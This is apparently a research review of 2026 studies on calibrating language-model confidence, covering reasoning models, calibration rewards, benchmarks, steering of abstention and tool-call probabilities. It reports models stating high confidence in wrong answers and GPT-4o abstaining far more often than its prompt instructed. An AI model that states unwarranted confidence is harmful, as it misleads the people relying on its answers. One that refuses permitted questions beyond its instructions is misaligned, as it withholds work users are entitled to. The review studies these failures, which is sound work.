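Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so a confidence figure can mean different things depending on when the model produces it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates the chance that the model will solve a problem from the chance that a particular finished answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the correct confidence before each attempt is 0.6. After each attempt, the ideal confidence would be near 1 if the answer is one of the six right ones and near 0 if it is one of the four wrong ones.

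#### Swapping in the opposite reasoning

After a model reasons, the probability of its final answer token can be a poor measure of confidence because it is often close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure on three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and labelled prompts as safe or unsafe. Across 64 sampled responses to each question, the answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to 99.9% of responses, whether or not the answer was right.

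Researchers took cases in which a model was nearly certain of one label and replaced its reasoning with reasoning that had led to the opposite label on another item from the same data set. In 92% to 100% of cases, the model's answer flipped to match the inserted reasoning, and the probability of the flipped answer was again close to 1.

The inserted reasoning was about a different question, so the number should have dropped if it measured doubt about the answer. It stayed near 1 because it measured how clearly the preceding text implied a label. Because the swap is an intervention, it is good evidence that the reasoning in these models determines the answer before the answer token appears. The test covered only that token, so the models may still have a usable sign of doubt elsewhere.

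The same paper compared two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct label without any reasoning. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning and received a reward when its label was right.

| Qwen3-8B on common-sense questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 |
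| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| Reinforcement learning, with the answer token trained separately | 82.4% | 0.106 |

When nearly every confidence is 1, the ECE is close to the error rate, so it falls whenever accuracy rises. This explains the small improvement in the third row, where Yaldiz and colleagues found that the confidence figures had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning strengthens sampled responses that earn a reward, but almost none of the samples had lower confidence for it to strengthen. The fix in the last row acts directly on the answer token. After a wrong answer, training pushes the probabilities of all the options towards being equal. The supervised model's better calibration may be partly due to the lack of reasoning, because the comparison changed both the training method and whether the model reasoned.

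#### Training moves the useful signal

Other measures use the whole stretch of reasoning instead of its last token. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, calculated a confidence at each position $\ell$ from the $k$ most probable next tokens:

$$c_\ell = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \log p(v)$$

The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very small probabilities. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a score of 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8.

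Researchers trained three versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same mathematics problems, each with a different method. Supervised fine-tuning used correct worked solutions from a larger model. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. In on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own solutions and learned to match the token probabilities that the larger model gave at each step. The researchers then tried to use confidence to predict which problems the model would solve, to abandon weak solutions partway through, and to choose among finished ones.

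| Training | Before reasoning: AUROC for solved problems | During: accuracy on AIME 2024, all tokens → 30% of tokens | After: accuracy of a vote among all solutions → among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% → 53.5% |

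The first and last columns average four sets of competition and textbook problems, and AIME is an American competition. The distilled model gave the best forecast before reasoning, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning gained the most from stopping early, and only the model trained with reinforcement learning had confidence that helped to choose among finished solutions. That last result doesn't contradict the swap experiment, because it uses the average confidence over all the tokens in the solution, of which the answer token is only one.

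An AUROC of 0.32 means that the model trained by reinforcement learning tended to start with *higher* confidence on the problems it would fail. Its confidence was still informative, since reversing the ranking would give 0.68, better than the 0.64 for distillation. However, an operator who assumed that high confidence was good would send the wrong problems for review. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so their figures are rough, but the reversal also appeared on the 500-problem set, with an AUROC of 0.26.

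How informative confidence was also changed within a single solution. In the reinforcement-learning model, confidence became informative only after the model had committed to an approach. In the distilled model, it was useful early on, but later in the solution it could be higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. When Li and colleagues used only the informative part of each solution, the reinforcement-learning model's average accuracy rose to 63.5%. The other two models still did worse than with an ordinary vote.

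Confidence averaged over a long solution can also reflect the solution's length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) warns that a length effect in the scoring can be mistaken for a signal of correctness. Shorter solutions are often more likely to be right, so a confidence measure that favours them will look informative. Anyone using such a measure should check whether it predicts errors better than token count does.

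### Why stated confidence stays high

Models use little of the scale when they state their confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence clustered at the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

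Models seem to state their confidence poorly even when they have information about whether they are right. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B trivia questions, and it answered 57% correctly. Its stated confidence was at or near the maximum 97.7% of the time and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.70, and a simple classifier trained on activations from a middle layer reached 0.84. The model's stated confidence left out most of this information, though the classifier's score doesn't show that the model uses it.

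Ordinary training gives a model little reason to state its confidence accurately. A reward for correct answers is the same whether the stated confidence is 0.3 or 0.95. Training on examples can also fail to teach accurate confidence, as Cacioli discovered by accident. He fine-tuned the model to state what share of ten attempts it got right, but used only questions where its most common answer was correct. Nearly all the targets were therefore high, and the AUROC fell to 0.51.

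After Cacioli added the questions that the model usually got wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.77, but the model now stated only two confidence values, 5% and 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. The stated confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but was off by about 17 points at both ends. Accuracy also fell, from 57% to 50%. Cacioli had not planned this second experiment and describes it as exploratory.

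### What calibration rewards achieve

A more direct approach is to reward accurate confidence during reinforcement learning. A common version of the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

with $z$ and $c$ as in the Brier score. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is smallest when the model states $c = p$. The remaining $z$ keeps the model from earning its reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

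This reward still has trouble with a model that almost never states a low figure. Wang and colleagues treat each confidence value as an option that the model picks with probability $\pi_i$. The training signal for option $i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the option's logit, $u_i$ its average reward and $J$ the average over all options. Take an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and a model that can state 0.95 or 0.30. Stating 0.30 earns 0.42 more on average. If the model picks it half the time, the signal is 0.106. If it picks it once in a hundred times, the signal is 0.004, about 25 times weaker, although the better choice is the same.

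The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each response is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's correctness, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The training set has equal numbers of examples at every target value, so the model starts reinforcement learning already using the full range of confidence values.

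| Qwen3-8B, stated confidence | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUROC | Maths: ECE | General questions: AUROC | General questions: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Calibration reward added | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then calibration reward | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

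Each figure averages eight benchmarks. All the training used mathematics, so the general questions show how much carries over. The calibration reward gave a 40% lower ECE there than a reward for right answers alone, but an error of 0.31 is still large. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning reduced the ECE on these questions from 0.47 to 0.25, but the AUROC also fell, to 0.61.

Wang and colleagues also report that the AUROC did not rise during training with the calibration reward, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement from 0.72 to 0.82 in their table. The two findings may come from different sets of questions. A safer conclusion is that these rewards reliably improve calibration but only sometimes improve discrimination.

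*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports results that fit that conclusion, from models trained on mathematics and tested on other kinds of question. For Qwen2.5-7B, a calibration reward cut the ECE from 0.50 to 0.20, and the paper's own variant, which also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning, cut it to 0.16. The AUROC was 0.54 with either method, compared with 0.50 under a reward for right answers alone. The model had become less confident in general but barely better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. The paper's variant worked better on Qwen3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.69.

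A large fall in overconfidence can nevertheless be useful. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions with the reward above. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%. Some of the improvement reflects better discrimination between right and wrong answers, since the trained model's Brier score was 0.166, lower than the 0.230 it would have had by stating 0.358 for every answer.

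Finlay and colleagues ask a model for its confidence twice, before and after its reasoning. They train the first figure on the model's success rate on the problem and the second on whether the particular answer was right. On one mathematics benchmark, their 7-billion-parameter model had less than half the expected calibration error (ECE) of the best model trained to give a single figure. The difference between the two figures may also help a reviewer, because a drop suggests that something in the reasoning lowered the model's chance of being right.

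### Figures for recent models

Most of the AUROC figures above come from small open models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of large commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, particular words in well-known books, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores of the 15 models, both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

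Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% correctly. Its Brier score was better than the 0.143 it would have got by stating 0.827 every time, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Part of that separation may come from telling arithmetic apart from questions about kiosks, which is easier than spotting a mistake within one subject. Newer models are not necessarily better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and did worse than Google's previous generation.

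Question difficulty affects calibration as much as the choice of model does. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where accuracy was 59%, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well.

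To vary difficulty alone, the researchers asked each model to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables give the true probabilities. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was 10%. Models marketed for reasoning had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 on the whole task, compared with 0.15 for the others, though the models in the two groups also differed in age and size.

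People show the same pattern. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is because confidence responds only partly to difficulty, which makes it too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Wang and colleagues saw this partial response even in a model trained with a calibration reward. Between an easier and a harder mathematics benchmark, the model's accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

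The largest calibration errors appear on questions chosen to be hard for AI. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which covers 2,500 expert-level questions, Claude Opus 4.6 has an accuracy of 34% and a calibration error of 46 points. GPT-5 Pro has 32% and 49 points, and Kimi K2.5 has 24% and 67 points. Newer entries are more accurate, at up to 55%, but two of them with accuracies of about 46% have calibration errors of 20 and 51 points.

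These errors are not directly comparable with ECE because Scale Labs squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. In the chatbot example, this would give 0.14 instead of 0.10. The selection of questions matters more than this difference in calculation. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models got it wrong, so the test contains a disproportionate share of questions that models get wrong, including some they answer confidently. The same models would probably be much better calibrated on the questions they get on a typical day.

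### Checks after a model or prompt changes

A threshold such as "send any answer with confidence below 0.8 to a doctor" is reliable only for the model, prompt and kind of question it was tested on. When any of these changes, the operator can rerun a fixed set of questions from real use with known answers and compare the results with the earlier ones. The set should include enough hard questions to report their results separately, because overconfidence on hard questions can cancel out underconfidence on easy ones in an overall average.

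The comparison needs both ECE, which measures calibration, and AUROC, which measures discrimination, because a change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), writing the confidence prompt in the language of the question instead of English slightly improved one method's discrimination but slightly worsened its calibration. With another method, discrimination fell a little. Counting how often each confidence value occurs also shows whether a new model has started to give nearly every answer the same confidence.

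If the system rescales its confidence, the operator should fit a new temperature on half of the questions and test it on the other half. A temperature fitted to an earlier model can make a better-calibrated one underconfident.

The error rate above the confidence threshold matters most in use, and measuring it takes more data than people tend to expect. If 20 of 200 answers with confidence above 0.8 are wrong, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 6% to 14%. That is too wide to tell whether an update raised the rate from 8% to 12%.

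For a reasoning model, the log should record whether the confidence was measured before the reasoning, during it or at the answer token, because further training can change which of these measurements is informative, or reverse its meaning. A model whose allowed reasoning length has changed needs the same tests as a new model. In ConfidenceBench, for example, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at the standard setting.

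## Whether confidence drives what the model does

A model could contain a good estimate of whether it is right without that estimate affecting its behaviour. To find out whether low confidence makes the hospital's chatbot decline to answer, someone would have to change the confidence and see whether the behaviour changes.

The logged figure comes too late to cause the model's behaviour, but the internal state it measures could. Kumaran and colleagues ran a four-phase experiment to test whether this state influences one kind of behaviour, abstaining from a question.

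### From measuring confidence to changing it

In Phase 1, the models answered 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each, and they could not decline to answer. One question was who received a particular engineering award in 2010, and the wrong options included "Golden Gate". The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling.

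Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. To see whether its Phase 1 confidence $C$ predicted which ones, the researchers fitted the curve

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C)}}$$

and found $\beta_0 = 2.75$ and $\beta_C = -4.87$. Near the middle of this curve, an extra 0.1 of confidence makes abstention about 12 percentage points less likely. When they added the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, and how closely Wikipedia text matched it, confidence still had about ten times the effect of any of the others.

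Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o abstains half the time at a confidence of about 77%, which they call its implicit threshold. That estimate comes from a curve that also includes question difficulty, whereas the coefficients above put the halfway point at 2.75/4.87, or 56%. The model shifts gradually from abstaining to answering as confidence rises, so neither figure is a cut-off.

Phase 2 shows only an association. For Phase 3, the researchers turned to steering, which requires access to a model's activations, so they used the open model Gemma 3 27B instead of GPT-4o. They ranked questions by how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining, a margin they calculated as

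$$m = C_{\text{best}} - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

$C_{\text{best}}$ is Gemma's confidence in its favourite among the four answers, and $C_{\text{abstain}}$ is its confidence in option 5. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of the prompt over 25 questions with high margins, subtracted the average over 25 with low margins, and added the resulting direction to the activations on 500 other questions. Gemma had answered all 50 original questions correctly, so the direction couldn't simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.

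Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Weaker steering had smaller effects. This is strong evidence that the direction influences abstention in Gemma, though it doesn't yet show that the direction represents confidence.

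#### Telling the model where to draw the line

In Phase 4, the prompt told the models to estimate silently how likely they were to be right, answer if the estimate was above a threshold of $T$%, and otherwise choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for help. The researchers varied $T$ from 0 to 100. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, and Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions the models declined to answer. For GPT-4o, the threshold and Phase 1 confidence affected abstention about equally.

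| Model | Abstention rate in Phase 2 | Confidence at which it abstained half the time in Phase 2 | Instructed threshold at which it abstained half the time when 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have 80% in the last column. DeepSeek came close, but GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time even when the prompt told it to answer if it was more than 46% sure.

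The wording of the instruction also mattered. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100%. An instruction to abstain can therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's confidence.

In Phase 4 the researchers changed the instruction, so this phase shows that instructions change behaviour. They didn't change the models' confidence, so the link between confidence and abstention is again an association. The case that confidence causes abstention therefore rests mainly on the steering in Phase 3.

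### What the steering changed

Steering could reduce abstention by making Gemma more confident in its answers, or by making it more willing to answer at the same confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate these routes. It estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through something measured in between. Their first mediator was the shift in confidence from abstaining to answering,

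$$M_1 = \Delta C_{\text{best}} - \Delta C_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from the same question without steering. The second, $M_2$, was the change in policy. To calculate it, they fitted one curve relating answer confidence to abstention without steering and another with steering, and took the difference between the curves at the same confidence.

The effect through each mediator is the product of two coefficients, how much steering moves the mediator and how much the mediator moves abstention. One unit of steering changed the log-odds of abstention by −0.82 in total, with −0.55 (67%) through $M_1$ and −0.22 (26%) through $M_2$. The researchers concluded that steering works mainly by redistributing confidence and leaves the decision policy largely unchanged.

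A direct effect of −0.32 also remained, so the three effects add up to 133% of the total, and these percentages can't be read as shares of a whole. The researchers acknowledge that effects in this kind of model don't have to add up to the total, but that makes it hard to interpret their statement that the two routes together account for 93%.

#### A mediator that almost restates the outcome

A bigger problem is the definition of $M_1$. Gemma picked whichever option had the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when $C_{\text{abstain}}$ was larger than $C_{\text{best}}$. $M_1$ is the change in $C_{\text{best}} - C_{\text{abstain}}$, the margin that determines this choice. Anything that makes Gemma abstain must push this margin below zero, so $M_1$ will seem to explain the effect whatever the steering did inside the model.

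Suppose that the best answer has a probability of 0.37 and abstaining 0.25, which were the averages without steering, and that an intervention adds 0.6 to the logit of the abstention option and changes no other logit. Because softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1, abstaining rises to 0.38 and the best answer falls to 0.31. The model abstains, and the analysis records a large shift of confidence away from answering. But the model's preference among the four real options hasn't changed, and the best answer still has 49% of the probability they share.

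The steering direction could work in this way, because the researchers built it from the same margin. Questions with high margins had an average answer confidence of 0.64 and an average abstention probability of 0.12. For those with low margins, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The direction therefore combines confidence in the answer with a tendency to choose option 5, and the experiment doesn't show which of them changed the behaviour.

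Several controls could help to separate the two:

- Recalculate the probabilities over the four real options only. If steering changes confidence in the answer, the leading option's share should change.
- Build the direction from questions with the same answer confidence but different abstention probabilities. If this direction works just as well, the original effect needn't involve confidence.
- Change what option 5 means, for example to "I am sure enough to bet on my answer". A push towards high confidence should then make option 5 more common, while a push away from option 5 itself would still make it rarer.
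- Steer in random directions of the same size, to see how much abstention changes when the push has no particular meaning.

#### A direction built before abstention was an option

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a later experiment on Gemma 4 31B that removed part of this problem. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. In a separate prompt, it saw its answer again and chose whether to abstain or commit to the answer, which would then be shown to a fictitious user.

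Kumaran built one steering direction from answers with high and low stated confidence, and another from answers with high and low token-probability confidence. Both used activations from just after the answer in the first stage, when the prompt had no abstention option, so neither could include a preference for that option. Kumaran then removed the part of each direction that it shared with the other, and applied what was left while the model decided whether to commit.

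Gemma 4 abstained more often when pushed towards low stated confidence and slightly less often when pushed towards high stated confidence. The decrease may have been small because the model seldom abstained to begin with. The two pushes were the same size, so both should have raised abstention if any disturbance of that size made the model cautious. Pushing along the direction specific to token-probability confidence also changed abstention.

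This is better evidence that a confidence-related state influences the decision. But the test covers only one model and one set of questions, and the state may combine an estimate of being right with a readiness to stand by the answer.

### Where stated confidence comes from

In the four-phase experiment, stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token-probability confidence. But it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token-probability confidence. Stated confidence must therefore contain information that is relevant to the decision to abstain but only weakly related to correctness.

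Kumaran and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence rating. Their steering experiments indicated that the model stores information for the rating at the line break after the answer. They tested this further with activation patching, which puts an activation from one run of the model into another.

The researchers first replaced the vectors of the answer's tokens with averages, which removed the information about what the answer was. On questions where the model's confidence had been high, its confidence rating dropped to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at one position in one layer at a time. Restoring it at the line break in layer 25 brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token brought back none.

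The researchers swapped line-break activations between questions to check whether they carried the content of the answer instead of a judgement about it. Putting an activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar confidence didn't produce this shift.

The line break comes before the request for a rating, and a token in this model can't attend to later text, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the request. The model must therefore begin to assess its answer before it reaches the request.

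The study's attention-blocking experiments show how much each link in the route matters:

| Blocked connection, in a short prompt | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From the colon before the rating to the question and answer | about 10%, the same as in a control |
| From the colon before the rating to the line break | about 21%, mostly in layers 30–36 |
| From the line break to the answer | about 20%, mostly in layers 22–28 |

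So the model doesn't seem to go back to the question and answer when it writes the rating. With a longer prompt, blocking the colon from attending directly to the line break had no effect, but blocking every later token from attending to the line break changed about 20% of ratings. The information therefore probably reaches the colon through the tokens in between.

Restoring the line-break activation recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, so the line break isn't the only place where the information is stored. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, replacing that activation with an average had no more effect than the control. Other measurements suggested that the reasoning text held the same information.

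Interventions just *before* the answer didn't change the rating, and the steering that changed abstention in Phase 3 acted at the corresponding position. The tasks differed, because in a multiple-choice question the model has already read the possible answers by then. Still, this is another reason not to assume that Phase 3 changed the state the model reports when it gives its confidence.

### Components that inflate confidence in wrong answers

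A judgement that a model stores may still be a poor one. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Llama families, that make them state high confidence in wrong answers. Their study also comes from outside Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma and produced all the studies by Kumaran and by Kumaran and colleagues.

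Zhao and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one, and changed nothing else. They measured the effect as the average logit of high ratings (70 to 99) minus that of low ratings (0 to 30). For some questions, the model was markedly less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong one. They used these cases to find the components responsible, so their results describe a selected kind of overconfidence.

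A gradient-based approximation scored the connections between components. The top 3,000 made up less than 0.6% of all connections in either model, and removing them cut the high-minus-low signal by 74% to 79%. The most important components were mainly feed-forward blocks and a few attention heads in the middle and later layers. At least eight of the top ten were the same across different sets of questions.

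A high score didn't always mean a large effect. Several feed-forward blocks in Llama's early layers ranked in the top ten, but replacing their outputs one at a time didn't reduce the signal at all. In Qwen, the effects of removing the top ten components individually added up to 20.3, while removing them together had an effect of 8.5. One would expect this of components that work in a chain, because removing any one of them stops much of the same signal.

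The researchers then intervened on the top ten components and tested the models on full question sets, including questions the models got right. Replacing these components' outputs with averages cut Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on one set from 0.570 to 0.018. For Qwen, steering the components worked better than averaging and reduced the error from 0.492 to 0.111.

These results show that the components influence stated confidence, but not that the models became better at recognising their mistakes. Llama's Brier score after the intervention was 0.161. A model that got 20% of its answers right and stated a confidence of 0.20 every time would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. The intervention may therefore have lowered stated confidence to a suitable level without making it more informative. An AUROC would help settle this.

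### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran's two-stage experiment compared how well stated confidence predicts whether a model's answer is correct with how well it predicts whether the model later commits to that answer or abstains. It covered eight models, four of them reasoning models, and question sets from factual trivia to Humanity's Last Exam. For each combination of model, questions and prompt, Kumaran subtracted the AUROC for correctness from the AUROC for the decision to commit or abstain.

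Both kinds of confidence predicted the model's decisions. Stated confidence predicted them clearly better than it predicted whether the model was right, with an average difference of 0.16 over 46 combinations. For token-probability confidence in the non-reasoning models, the average difference was only 0.015, so it predicted decisions about as well as correctness.

A difference like this can arise even if stated confidence is just a poor estimate of correctness. Suppose the hospital's chatbot answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly. It states high confidence in 80 answers, of which 57 are right, and low confidence in 20, of which 13 are right. If it withholds exactly the 20 low-confidence answers, confidence predicts withholding perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.52.

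Kumaran tried to rule out this problem by subtracting the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but had no consistent relation to correctness (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate signal of readiness to commit.

The test supports only the weaker conclusion that stated confidence contains something that affects or accompanies the decision but does not predict whether the answer is right. This may be a mistake about correctness rather than a separate readiness signal. If a model misjudges an answer and uses the same misjudgement for both its rating and its decision, the remainder will predict the decision but not the truth.

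Inside Gemma 4, the difference was larger. A simple classifier predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 from activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt about committing. A classifier for correctness reached only 0.66, and the directions used by the two classifiers were almost at right angles. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because the decision depends on the model's own computation, while correctness depends on facts that the model may not have and that a classifier then couldn't recover from its activations.

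### Strong influence, weak evidence of truth

A number can strongly influence a model's behaviour because the model uses the state behind it, regardless of how closely that state tracks the truth. Steering Gemma in Phase 3 raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Accuracy would have fallen much further if most of the extra answers had been ones the model was likely to get wrong.

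GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour shows the same weakness. Abstaining on more than half of the questions raised its accuracy from 63.7% to 69.1% on the ones it answered. If its answers had otherwise stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

The prompt can also change whether a model abstains without changing its answer. In Kumaran's two-stage experiment, GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the factual questions when the prompt urged caution and on 35% when it didn't. The model had already given its answers, so their accuracy was the same under both prompts.

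Kumaran suggests that training may reward models for sounding cautious and abstaining when appropriate without tying the underlying state to correctness, but the experiments didn't test this. Evidence that confidence drives abstention would help the hospital predict which questions the chatbot will decline. To find out whether those are the questions it would get wrong, the staff would have to make it answer them and have a doctor mark the answers.

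## Whether tool-selection probabilities explain an agent's choice

Besides abstaining, a model may be able to call tools. Suppose the hospital connects its chatbot to a dose calculator and two search engines for clinical guidelines, so that it can call one of them or answer directly. The log records a probability for the tool it called. This probability shows how likely the choice was, but not whether it was right or what led to it.

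### How a call gets its probability

An agent's prompt contains a description of each tool, a template for the format of a call, and the user's request. The probability of a whole call covers the decision to start one and the arguments, such as the drug and the patient's weight, as well as the tool's name:

$$P(\text{whole call}) = P(\text{start a call}) \times P(\text{name} \mid \text{start}) \times P(\text{arguments} \mid \text{name})$$

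With values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the product is 0.51. One log might report 0.90 for this call and another 0.51, and the second figure is lower mostly because of uncertainty about the arguments, not the tool.

Brackets, quotation marks and field labels are also tokens, so their probabilities lower a call's score. Twenty of them at 0.99 each would multiply it by 0.82. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) left these tokens out of the score on eight open models. Calibration improved, but the score separated right calls from wrong ones hardly any differently, which makes sense if formatting lowers most scores by a similar factor.

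Logging only the first token of a tool's name takes less compute but can mislead. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a list where the tools for weather, news, stock prices and directions all had names beginning with "get". A high probability for that token doesn't show which of the four the model favors.

Developers can also force a call. Some systems put the start of the call in the prompt, so the model only fills in the name and arguments. Others block every token that couldn't continue a valid call and rescale the remaining probabilities. Suppose the model gives ordinary text a probability of 0.92, a search engine 0.06 and the calculator 0.02. If the system allows only the two tools, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The log then shows 0.75 for the search engine, which the model would have called 6% of the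 time without the restriction.

### Two search tools at 0.45

Now suppose the log shows 0.45 for each of the two search engines and 0.10 for the calculator. The model looks undecided, since no tool reaches even 0.5. But the two engines do the same job, so the probability of a search is 0.90. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, shows the same difference:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy over the three tools is 1.37 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58. Over the two functions, searching and calculating, it is 0.47 bits. *Tools in the Loop* (2025) recommends calculating entropy over functions when there are many ways to express the same call. Arguments can cause the same problem, because two calls can differ only in spacing or argument order. When Ye and colleagues grouped sampled calls by their parsed structure instead of their exact text, entropy detected errors better.

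Which tools count as the same depends on what someone wants to know. If one search engine sends questions to an outside company, a privacy officer needs that engine's probability, 0.45. A doctor who wants to know whether the chatbot will look something up needs the combined probability of both engines, 0.90. Adding a third copy of the engine could lower each one's probability to 0.30 without making a search any less likely.

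### Whether the probability predicts a wrong call

Subramani and colleagues compared the raw product of token probabilities with two corrected versions. The simpler one groups past calls by raw confidence and reports the share of each group that was right. The other, MICE (model-internal confidence estimators), also uses the model's intermediate layers. It turns each layer's activations into a draft of the call and measures how similar the draft is to the final version. A classifier trained on 1,500 calls then combines these similarities with the raw confidence. The idea is that a call that takes shape gradually may deserve more trust than one that changes drastically in the last few layers.

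The test covered 750 requests, 50 tools and three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers also calculated how an agent would score if it used each estimate to decide which calls to execute. A right call scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 or −9, and doing nothing scores 0.

| Estimate | Calibration error | Average gain if a wrong call costs 1 | Average gain if a wrong call costs 9 |
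|---|---|---|---|
| Raw product | 0.18 to 0.31 | −0.21 to 0.02 | −1.53 to −0.32 |
| Recalibrated by group | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0.00 |
| MICE, best version | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

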